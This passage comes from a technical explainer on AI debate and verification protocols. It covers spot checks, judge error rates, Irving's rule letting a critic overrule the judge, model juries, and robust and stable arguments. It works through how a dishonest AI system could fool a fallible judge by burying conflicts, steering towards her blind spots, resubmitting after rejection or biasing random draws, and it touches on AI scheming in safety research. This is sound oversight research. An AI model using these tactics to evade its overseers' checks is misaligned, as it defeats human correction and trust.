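If *C* is correct, the two answers always match. If *C* has a wrong entry in row 3 and column 7, for example, they differ at least half the time. In row 3, changing only the seventh number in *t* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers by a fixed nonzero amount. The difference therefore can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two lists exposes the error. This gives *q* = 1/2 for any wrong *C*, however the AI system chose it.

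The example uses 20-by-20 matrices. The judge wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. The table compares a full multiplication with five random tests that together take the same effort.

| | One full multiplication | Five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correct check passes a wrong product | 0 | 1/2 for each test |
| Wrong products accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
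| Correct products accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both targets | No | Yes |

The full multiplication would catch every error if the judge did it perfectly, but under the model she has only a 93.8% chance of doing so. Each small test is easier, and she does it correctly about 99% of the time. Five is the only number of tests that works, because four would let through up to 6.5% of wrong products, and with six the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls below 90%.

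Much of the remaining risk that the judge rejects a correct product comes from the prover, which Zhang and colleagues assume answers inadequately 1% of the time. If it always answered adequately, the judge would accept a correct product at least 95.8% of the time with five tests, which is better than with the full multiplication.

However, the advantage of splitting the work depends on assumptions about how hard each task is. The model sets *c* equal to *f* × e^(−*ℓ*/*r*), where *f* rises with effort and expertise, *r* rises with expertise, and *ℓ* is the *cognitive load*, or how much the judge has to read and keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small test. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, that check would also meet both targets and would accept at least 96.6% of correct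 products.

The example may also make splitting look better than it is. Dividing 120 units of effort among five tests leaves 24 for each, but the formula for *f* reaches its maximum of 0.995 at both 24 and 120 units, so the judge loses no reliability by spreading her effort. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the small checks must be enough easier to make up for the reduced effort and the extra chances to fail.

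### Simulations without people

The paper's experiments used only language models, so they don't test whether people can do what the theory requires. Most of the data came from *Trust but Verify*, in which one model defended an answer and another accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

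The results depended on the questions and the models. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance. When GPT-5.5 defended answers to the harder questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, Gemini accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

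Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 when Sonnet only had to argue for a plausible wrong answer. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing. This difference could also be due to chance.

None of these rates is an estimate of *q* or *c*. Haiku chose its own challenges instead of carrying out prescribed checks, and it did not add up evidence towards a threshold. We can also learn little about the best deceptive strategy from testing two. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't apply to ordinary language models talking to each other in this way.

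### Where would *q* and *c* come from?

The theorems take *q* and *c* as given, so anyone who uses them must justify both numbers. Justifying *q* takes a task with a complete list of requirements, a mathematical test such as Freivalds', or something similar. Most arguments in ordinary language offer neither. A judge can ask an AI system to defend its weakest premise, but nobody knows how often a false claim would fail that test. Asking this may help her decide what to look at, but it doesn't count as a check in the model.

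Even a valid *q* applies only to the claim as the judge checks it. If the list leaves out the time speakers need to walk between buildings, the schedule can pass every check and still be unworkable. Comparing the timetable with the records also won't reveal errors in the records themselves.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. Suppose a dishonest AI system can submit a new schedule after each rejection, and each faulty schedule has an independent 5% chance of acceptance. The chance that the judge accepts a faulty schedule within ten attempts is about 40%.

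Estimating *c* would require experiments with people, and Zhang and colleagues suggest how to run them. Three groups would have the same amount of time. One would review a whole claim at once, another would make small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and the third would make the same small checks but ask for evidence as they went along. Comparing the groups would show whether splitting the work helps, and whether asking for evidence along the way adds anything.

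Existing measurements suggest that high values of *c* will be hard to reach. Among the specialists in *FindTheFlaws*, only the programmers were right about 98% of the time, and the panel that checked sentences on surgery was right about 90% of the time. At the panel's rate, a judge whose checks expose half of all false claims needs six passes, and a true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving all six is only 53%. Better tools might help, such as a side-by-side display that makes two records easier to compare correctly.

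Zhang and colleagues accept that, as with the halving protocol, an average success rate isn't enough. Their proof requires *c* to hold after every possible conversation, including those with an AI system that is trying to make the judge fail. Such a system could give accurate answers but bury the relevant times in a long list, or wait until the judge was tired.

Suppose the judge performs 98% of checks correctly on average, but only 60% of those on one confusing requirement out of 20. If a dishonest AI system puts the schedule's only conflict in that requirement, each random check has a 3% chance of exposing it. If the judge relies on her average and accepts after 60 passes, she could accept the false schedule up to 16% of the time, instead of the promised 5%. If she always misreads that requirement, *c* is zero and no number of checks will expose the conflict.

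## What if the judge is wrong about the same questions every time?

If a judge always gives the same wrong answer to a question, repeating the question won't correct the error. The protocol has to reach the right verdict through other questions that the judge answers correctly. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a rule under which a claim wins only if its argument would still hold if a limited share of the answers were wrong, no matter which ones. The rule can stop a dishonest claimant from exploiting the judge's consistent errors, but it also rejects true claims that depend on too few questions.

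### Asking something else

A judge who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still know that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, and that parliaments usually meet in capitals. An argument built from those two facts avoids the question she gets wrong.

Irving makes this point more generally in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A debate is a shortcut through a long procedure that would consult people at many points, and it is safe only if the full procedure would give a safe answer when real people answer its questions. The procedure needs enough answers to each question to cope with random errors, and different questions to cope with systematic ones.

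Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. More realistically, developers would have a procedure that is safe if people make no errors or only random ones, and the protocol would have to handle systematic errors. No protocol can handle unlimited errors, so he assumes a limit on them.

### Limiting the share of errors

Irving assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from a distribution *μ*, which specifies how likely each question is to come up. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 0.1%, the judge can be wrong about at most one of them.

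Nobody needs to know which one. Irving expects that developers can handle known errors separately. For example, if people often misjudge compass directions, a map program could answer those questions instead.

The assumption also doesn't require errors to be independent. A single misconception could cause all of them, as long as the questions it affects make up no more than *ε* of the total. This is an advantage over majority voting, which can fail when judges share a misconception.

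### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving's rule lets the critic overrule the judge on a limited set of questions. The critic marks the set, which can make up at most *ε* of all questions, as measured by *μ*. Whenever the protocol would put a marked question to the judge, the critic can replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If the claim is false, an honest critic can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. By assumption, the critic's allowance covers all of them. The debate then goes as it would with a judge who never errs, and the false claim loses.

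A dishonest critic will use the same power against a true claim. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claimant can win exactly when some argument for her claim still holds after any change to an *ε*-fraction of the answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions, and three separate lines of argument support a true claim. Each line has ten steps, each step is a different question, and any one line is enough to establish the claim. One wrong answer breaks a line. At *ε* = 0.1%, the critic can rewrite one answer and break one line, but either of the other two still establishes the claim. At *ε* = 0.3%, he can rewrite one answer in each line, so none of them establishes the claim.

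The critic's changes add to the judge's own errors, so for a true claim, up to a fraction 2*ε* of the questions may have wrong answers. The table shows how many of the three lines survive in the worst case.

| *ε* | Answers the critic can rewrite | Lines left if the judge makes no errors | Lines left if she makes as many errors as *ε* allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
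| 0.3% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Arguments that form a single chain do badly under this rule. The closing balance in the ledger example depends on all 1,024 additions, so a critic who can rewrite one of them can defeat any true balance. The next section covers which arguments can withstand some wrong answers.

Realistic error rates would require a lot of redundancy. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* passed 2% of flawed programs. If *ε* were 2%, the critic could rewrite 20 of the 1,000 answers, so the claimant would need at least 21 separate lines, or 41 if the judge could also make 20 errors of her own. Some of the programmers' errors were presumably random, and voting could remove those, but nobody has measured how many would remain.

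Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. The critic can then mark a set of questions only if he can describe it efficiently. The set of all questions about compass directions is easy to describe, but a set of thousands of unrelated questions that the judge gets wrong may not be. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee would still hold, but he is not confident.

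### Ordinary questions and debate questions

The meaning of *ε* depends on the distribution *μ*, and Irving distinguishes two candidates for it. A *natural distribution* might consist of the questions people normally receive. The *induced distribution* consists of the questions judges face at the end of debates, once the debaters have learned to play well.

The mix of questions a judge gets in debates can be very different from the mix in ordinary life, because debaters influence which questions reach her. Suppose she is wrong about one ordinary question in 1,000, and the questions she gets wrong come up 500 times as often in debates as in ordinary life. She will then be wrong about half the questions she gets in debates. More generally, let *ε* be her error rate on ordinary questions. If no question is more than *C* times as common in debates as in ordinary life, her error rate in debates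 is at most *C* × *ε*. The basic rules of debate do not keep *C* small.

Measuring errors on the induced distribution avoids this problem, and developers can see which questions it contains by looking at the debates. But further training of the debaters may change those questions, so earlier measurements may no longer apply. Irving stresses that the limit on errors is an assumption whichever distribution is used. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes "good human input", which also requires choosing a distribution.

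### A saved copy of the critic

Even if *μ* is known, the critic's choice is too large to be a move in a debate, because the debaters have to be able to state each move. Writing the choice out in full would mean listing whether the critic marks each possible question, and there are about 6 × 10³⁵ ways to fill 25 characters with letters and spaces.

Irving's solution borrows a technique called *cross-examination*. Instead of a list, the protocol uses a saved copy of the AI system that plays the critic:

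1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of the critic, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. It draws sample questions from *μ* and asks Cliff whether to reject each one, to check that the rejection rate is no higher than *ε*.
4. The claimant and the critic debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, the critic decides the answer.

The protocol restores Cliff to the saved state before each question, so earlier questions can't affect Cliff's answers. Cliff therefore works like a fixed, unwritten list of answers. Both debaters can anticipate what Cliff will reject, and the claimant can look for an argument that avoids those questions.

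Checking the rejection rate should take little effort because it uses no human answers. We would expect about ten rejections in 10,000 sample questions at a rate of 0.1%, and about 30 at a rate of 0.3%. If the protocol disqualified any critic whose copy rejected 20 or more, it would fail to catch the higher rate about 2% of the time.

The construction is incomplete, however, because Cliff has to be ready for every question before the debate begins. An honest critic would need to work out in advance which of the questions the debate might reach are ones the judge gets wrong.

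Irving suggests that the protocol might build up Cliff gradually as the debate moves from a claim to its subclaims, but he doesn't know how. The protocol can't simply divide the allowance between branches of an argument, because different branches can lead to the same question. Suppose two branches both depend on whether a medical trial was randomised. If each branch had its own share of the allowance, Cliff might reject the question in one branch and accept it in the other.

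### Wei Dai's objections

In the online discussion of Irving's proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify *ε* by experiment. Many of the questions that people would answer in a debate have no independent source of correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving gave two replies. Teams of people with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing ordinary judges with these teams would reveal something about *ε* if *μ* is known. Alternatively, developers could raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", but thought developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

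The comparison with expert teams would at least provide evidence about the judge's error rate. If a team found no errors in about 3,000 answers to questions drawn from *μ*, we could be 95% confident that the rate of errors the team can detect is below 0.1%. The team would still miss any mistake that its members share with the judge. Setting *ε* by the resources needed to tolerate it shows only how much error developers can allow for, which may be less than judges make.

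Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the theory needs a more detailed model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A judge's error rate can therefore change even if the questions stay the same. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the psychology of the judgements that AI training depends on.

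Dai's other objection was that the critic's allowance might cover everything relevant to the claim. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The claimant says a particular program will stop, and *μ* makes all programs equally likely. The oracle's answers about this program and other relevant programs are a tiny fraction of the total, so the critic can rewrite them all. The claimant will then find it very hard to win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

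The same thing happens in the example with three lines of argument if *μ* covers a million equally likely questions instead of 1,000. At *ε* = 0.1%, the critic can change 1,000 answers. The argument still uses only 30 answers, so he can change them all.

Dai asked whether the critic chooses his questions after seeing the claim. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set *ε*, but in his protocol the critic does see the claim first. If the critic had to choose before seeing the claim, he would find it harder to target a particular one. This wouldn't hurt an honest critic who already knew all the judge's errors, but he would have to work out even more in advance than the saved copy requires.

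A narrower *μ* would also limit the critic's power. If *μ* covered only the 30 questions in the argument, an *ε* of 0.1% wouldn't let the critic rewrite any of the answers. But that would mean assuming the judge is right about all 30, which is the assumption behind the original theorems. A broad *μ* makes the limit on errors easier to believe, but it also gives a dishonest critic more answers to rewrite.

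### Evidence that shares a flaw

Even if the judge is right about every piece of evidence, she may combine the pieces incorrectly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in plans to have AI systems do AI safety research. That research would produce an overall assessment of how likely the next AI system is to be *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective.

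Suppose ten research papers each support the safety of a new system, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. A judge who correctly evaluated each paper could still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

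Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlations. The AI systems doing the research may share training data and parameters, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods and assumptions. Some dependencies don't show up when we compare papers two at a time. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

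Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so it is clear how the parts combine. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine them. Irving's rule doesn't solve this problem, because it only corrects wrong answers to single questions. A debate could include further questions about how the papers are related, but answering them would also require difficult judgements.

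Selecting a few key papers would make the correlations easier to understand, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing methods on research projects whose results are known, and on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that training AI systems to win human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a system starts out making equal numbers of two kinds of error, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. If the system stops making the errors that reviewers catch, 90% of the remaining errors will be the kind they usually miss. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the argument is about systems that are not scheming.

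### Juries with different blind spots

If jurors have different blind spots, a jury can reduce the share of questions on which the final ruling is systematically wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy in a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Debaters can steer an argument towards one juror's blind spots, but this helps them less if most other jurors don't share them.

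Suppose each juror always misreads a fixed set of 5% of questions, and these sets are independent between jurors. The table shows the share of questions that a majority misreads, and how likely a debate with 1,024 possible final questions is to contain at least one of them. The last column assumes that everyone also misreads an additional 1% of questions.

| Jurors | Questions that most jurors misread | At least one among 1,024 questions | At least one, if everyone also misreads a shared 1% |
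|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

In Irving's terms, a diverse jury has a smaller *ε*, so the critic needs a smaller allowance and true claims need fewer separate lines of argument. But a debater with enough questions to choose from can still find one that most of the 11 jurors misread. With a million questions, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one such question exists, even if the jurors share no misconceptions.

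Voudouris also warns that juries can amplify biases their members share. Confirmation bias, for example, could push most jurors towards the same wrong answer, and a majority vote would then be wrong more often than a single juror.

Tests with language models show how hard it can be to find judges that are wrong about different questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of questions within juries made up of a single model. A jury that mixed models from different families also did worse than independent judges would have. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55% of the time.

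Question difficulty doesn't seem to account for most of these shared errors. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap Kohli found between the nine models' majority vote and independent judges, or about 14% with a finer measure.

### Should jurors talk to each other?

Discussion could help jurors correct one another, or it could spread one juror's mistake to the rest. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small language models from three companies discuss their answers in groups of three. The tasks included estimating the number of discs in a jar and detecting sabotage by an AI agent. The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their members' initial answers, but groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

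*SLMJury* found no benefit from having models discuss whether an answer was right or wrong. No group did better than its strongest member working alone, which is a harder standard than the average of the members' answers.

Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, how much weight to give members' confidence, and whether to combine people with AI systems.

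Carro and colleagues tested panels of three or seven language models that judged debates about science and technology. They instructed some models to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. When most members of a panel made up of copies of one model started from the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

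Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. In seven-member panels made up of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though the drop could be due to chance. Members of these single-model panels tended to give in to the majority whether it was right or wrong. Minority members who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had a wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, minority members gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

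The judges on the diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned personal backgrounds, so the results can't show which kind of diversity helped. The debaters argued for fixed statements, so they couldn't look for questions that a whole panel would misjudge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury be reliable on the worst question a debater could steer it to, but these experiments measured only average accuracy.

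## Which arguments survive some wrong rulings?

An argument survives some wrong rulings if many of its steps would have to be wrong before its conclusion changed. A dishonest claimant then has to tell many lies, and a judge can find one by checking a few steps at random. Two papers from 2026 build protocols on this idea. The protocols restrict the argument instead of improving the judge, and the proofs still assume that the judge is right about the steps she checks. In a deep debate, even a 1% rate of false rejections would hide the effect of a lie, but asking other judges to confirm each rejection largely solves this problem if the errors are random.

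### When every answer matters

Spot checks fail if one answer can reverse the result. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for a single prover. "ROM" stands for *random oracle model*, in which the oracle's answers are random, so its answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other.

The proof uses a computation whose result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so one wrong answer can reverse it. If a prover lies about one randomly chosen answer out of 1,000, a verifier who checks 100 of them has only a 10% chance of finding the lie.

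More elaborate questioning doesn't help. Suppose an honest prover has convinced the verifier that the number is even. Reversing one answer that she never looked at makes the number odd, but a dishonest prover can work out what the honest one would have sent before the change and send the same messages. The verifier sees no difference, so she accepts. Barbara and colleagues show that this deception works even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power. The number of questions a reliable verifier asks must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the computation.

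In a debate, an honest critic who knew the answers could point to the lie. But debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, so they look for protocols with a single prover.

The impossibility result doesn't rule out every such protocol, because human answers are not random. Chen and colleagues prove that one question is enough if the oracle's answers follow a sufficiently simple algebraic formula. However, the verifier must evaluate the formula at a random point, which may not correspond to any question a person could answer. Their other approach is to restrict the computation.

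### Spot-checking a robust computation

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change, whichever ones they are. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. If 16 of the supporting answers changed, 50 papers would still support the claim, but a 17th change would reverse the result. The computation can therefore tolerate changes to about 16% of its answers.

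In many computations, later questions depend on earlier answers. If a reviewer excludes a study, for example, nobody asks about its results. Under the definition, the later questions are therefore worked out again after each change, and only the changes themselves count towards *ε*.

The protocol of Chen and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
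2. It sends the verifier a *checksum* of the answers at each stage. This is a short summary that matches only one of the records close to the correct one, so the prover can't switch between different records later.
3. The two carry out a *proof of proximity*. The verifier reads only a few entries, but if she accepts, the record is very probably close to one that leads to the claimed output.
4. She puts the questions in those entries to the oracle and compares the answers. She also checks that they are the questions the computation should have asked, since the prover could have substituted others.

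If the claim is false and the computation is robust, more than a fraction *ε* of the answers must be lies. The verifier therefore needs on the order of 1/*ε* questions to find a lie, and more questions if the computation has several stages.

A simpler version uses cryptography to commit the prover to its record, and the verifier then checks 2/*ε* randomly chosen answers. With *ε* at 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, and the chance of missing every lie is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The number of checks is the same for a record of ten thousand answers as for one of ten million.

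The protocol doesn't test whether the computation is robust. If only 49 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is false, but one lie would make it look true, and 13 random checks would probably miss it. Anyone who relies on this protocol has to establish in advance that the computation is robust, even when the claim is false.

### Spot checks by a judge who errs

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is error-prone. But their verifier rejects the claim if even one check fails, so the protocol is sensitive to the judge's errors. They don't analyse this sensitivity. With *ε* at 1%, an honest prover must pass 200 checks. If the judge errs at random on 1% of checks, the honest prover passes all 200 only 13% of the time, which is no better than a dishonest prover might do against a perfect judge.

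The verifier could allow a few failures instead. Suppose *ε* is 10% and the judge errs independently on 2% of checks. An honest prover's entries then fail 2% of checks, while a dishonest prover's fail at least 11.6%. If the verifier makes 100 checks and allows up to five failures, she rejects an honest prover 1.5% of the time and accepts a dishonest one at most 2% of the time. This works because the judge's error rate is well below *ε*.

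Robustness also gives some protection against systematic errors. If the judge always gets 2% of the answers wrong, a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers still produces the right output. It then tolerates lies in only another 8%, so the verifier needs 2/0.08 = 25 random checks instead of 20. But to pass these checks, an honest prover must record the answers the judge would give, including her mistakes.

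### Lies that nobody can find

Even in a debate, the critic may know that an argument contains a lie without being able to find it. In the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest claimant says the number has no factors, and splits the range of possible factors into intervals. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know one of the intervals contains a factor. But finding the right interval could take too long for any computer. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it defeats protocols like halving, in which the critic must find the false part.

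In prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The claimant then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. This lets the critic undermine an honest claimant's correct argument by being slightly too doubtful about many of its subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *ρ-stable*. If each subclaim's answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a *ρ*% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. An honest claimant needs a stable argument to win, but a dishonest one loses on average even if the argument is unstable. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of them later found and fixed the error.

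### Measuring how delicate an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li and colleagues, replaces the critic's estimates with a random draw. Suppose a claimant has to show that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and she lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If her claim is false, at most half really do, so she lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she listed. A critic who knows nothing about the papers can pick one from her list at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding a lie.

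If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one lie may be enough to create that majority, and the critic's chance of finding it is only 1/50. The table shows how this chance depends on her margin.

| Papers listed as supporting the claim (of 99) | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
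| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

In these examples, *ρ* is one divided by the critic's chance of finding a lie. It is 4 with exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers. The general term for this quantity is *fractional block sensitivity*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most *ρ*.

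To calculate *ρ*, the critic gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if wrong must have a total weight of at least 1, and *ρ* is the smallest total weight for the whole argument that meets this condition. The critic then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If the claim is false, the claimant's lies have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

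Weights matter when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the claim depends on one essential premise as well as a majority of the 99 papers. The premise needs a weight of 1, because a lie about it would be enough on its own to support a false claim. Each of the 66 supporting papers needs only 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so the critic checks the premise about 20% of the time and a random supporting paper otherwise.

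One wrong answer could reverse this conclusion, so the argument isn't robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, but the critic still has a good chance of finding a lie. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that any *ε*-robust argument has a *ρ* of roughly 1/*ε* or less, because equal weights are enough to give that bound.

### A debate that penalises delicate arguments

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for *ρ* and on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Each level then works as follows:

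1. The claimant splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from her answers to the claim, she loses.
2. The critic calculates *ρ* for her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws a subclaim at random according to the weights, and the claimant has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

After *d* levels, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim, and the claimant wins if her answer matches the ruling.

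Suppose the original claim is false. At each level, the critic has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of drawing another false answer, so over *d* levels the judge has at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of seeing a false answer at the end. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, the debaters must repeat the debate 3,067 times to have a 95% chance of exposing the claimant. That is far fewer than the number of final subclaims, which is about 9.5 billion if each split produces 99 of them.

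A claimant can't avoid this by hiding one lie among many subclaims. If a wrong answer to any one of them could reverse the conclusion, *ρ* would be at least the number of subclaims, which would exceed the limit. If only a few could reverse it, the critic would have a good chance of drawing the false one. Honest play is also the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions and requires the critic to adapt to the claimant's strategy.

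Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better in general. If every split has a *ρ* of at least 4, a checker needs at least 922 questions over five levels to be right 95% of the time, even if they can see the entire tree of subclaims, have the help of an honest critic, and can ask the oracle any questions they like. Whatever questions they plan to ask, some set of final answers would reverse the conclusion, and they are unlikely to check any answer in that set.

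This bound counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the halving protocol, where the judge answers only one question but the critic already knows all 1,024 entries in the ledger. If he didn't know them, the new protocol wouldn't help him much. A claim that two halves are both correct has a *ρ* of 2, and after ten levels of halving he would find a single false entry only once in 1,024 debates, the same rate as picking an entry at random.

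The proof assumes that the final subclaims are all different questions and that the oracle is a black box. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will need a different model of human judgement.

### What a 1% error rate does

Li and colleagues assume that the judge's final ruling is correct, so an honest claimant always wins and one lost debate proves the claimant lied. They don't consider a judge who errs, but we can add an error rate to their figures.

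With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, a dishonest claimant may face a ruling on a lie in only 0.1% of debates. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest claimant loses 1% of debates. If the judge also misses 1% of lies, the dishonest claimant loses 1.1%. Over 3,067 debates, the honest claimant would lose about 31 and the dishonest one about 34, a difference too small to tell them apart.

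The table shows how the problem grows with depth when a single lost debate defeats the claim. The last column applies if a rejection counts only after two more judges independently confirm it.

| Levels | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Honest claimant loses at least once | Same, if three judges must reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 10% | 0.001% |
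| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 38% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 85% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 766 | over 99.9% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3,067 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Counting the lost debates instead would take a very large sample. The judge would have to rule on about 120,000 debates to distinguish a 1% loss rate from a 1.1% loss rate with 95% reliability, whichever is the true rate. She would also need to know her own error rate very precisely.

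Confirming rejections takes much less work, because few rulings need a second opinion. Over 3,067 debates, an honest claimant would face about 31 rejections, so checking them would add only about 31 rulings. The chance of exposing a dishonest claimant is still about 94% if each judge misses 1% of lies. If each judge misses 10%, all three reject a lie only 73% of the time, and the protocol needs about 37% more debates.

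These figures assume that the judge's error rate is the same for every subclaim, but in the published protocol the critic makes the random draw himself. Cheating on the draw doesn't help him if the judge is perfect, because an honest claimant wins whichever subclaim he picks, but if the judge is fallible, he can pick the hardest one. If judges wrongly reject that subclaim 5.5% of the time, he has about a 40% chance of winning at least one of 3,067 debates, even if three judges must agree. Requiring five judges would reduce this to about 0.2%. The debaters could also make the draw together, using a joint coin toss like the one in the protocol for stochastic oracles.

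### Conceding what the judge will misread

Confirmation doesn't help when all the judges misread the same subclaim. But if the argument is redundant, the claimant can concede that subclaim and still win. If she expects the judge to reject one of her 66 supporting papers, she can list only the other 65.

Each concession makes the remaining argument more delicate. With 66 papers, *ρ* is 3.9, and with 65 it is 4.1, which is over a limit of 4. A higher limit allows more concessions but makes lies harder to catch.

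| Limit on *ρ* | Supporting papers she can concede (of 66) | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 in 100,000 |

This works only if the claimant can predict the judge's mistakes. Under the critic's rewriting rule, she doesn't have to know which questions the judge gets wrong, but her argument needs enough redundancy to survive the worst case.

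Redundancy also makes the judge's blind spots less useful to a dishonest claimant. In the halving protocol, the claimant can win with one false step that the judge always accepts. With redundancy, a claimant who lists 66 of 99 papers at every split needs at least 17 false answers each time. Over five levels, that makes at least 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, false final subclaims. If the judge always accepts half of them, the chance of catching a lie falls by half, and the claimant is sure of winning only if the judge accepts them all. This protection depends on the subclaims being different questions, because otherwise one misconception could lead the judge to accept many of them.

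### Which real arguments have enough redundancy?

Reviews of evidence are the most promising case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority would survive even if up to a sixth of all the studies had critical flaws. They also suggest that a programmer could support a piece of code with many tests, so that the argument for it doesn't depend on any single test.

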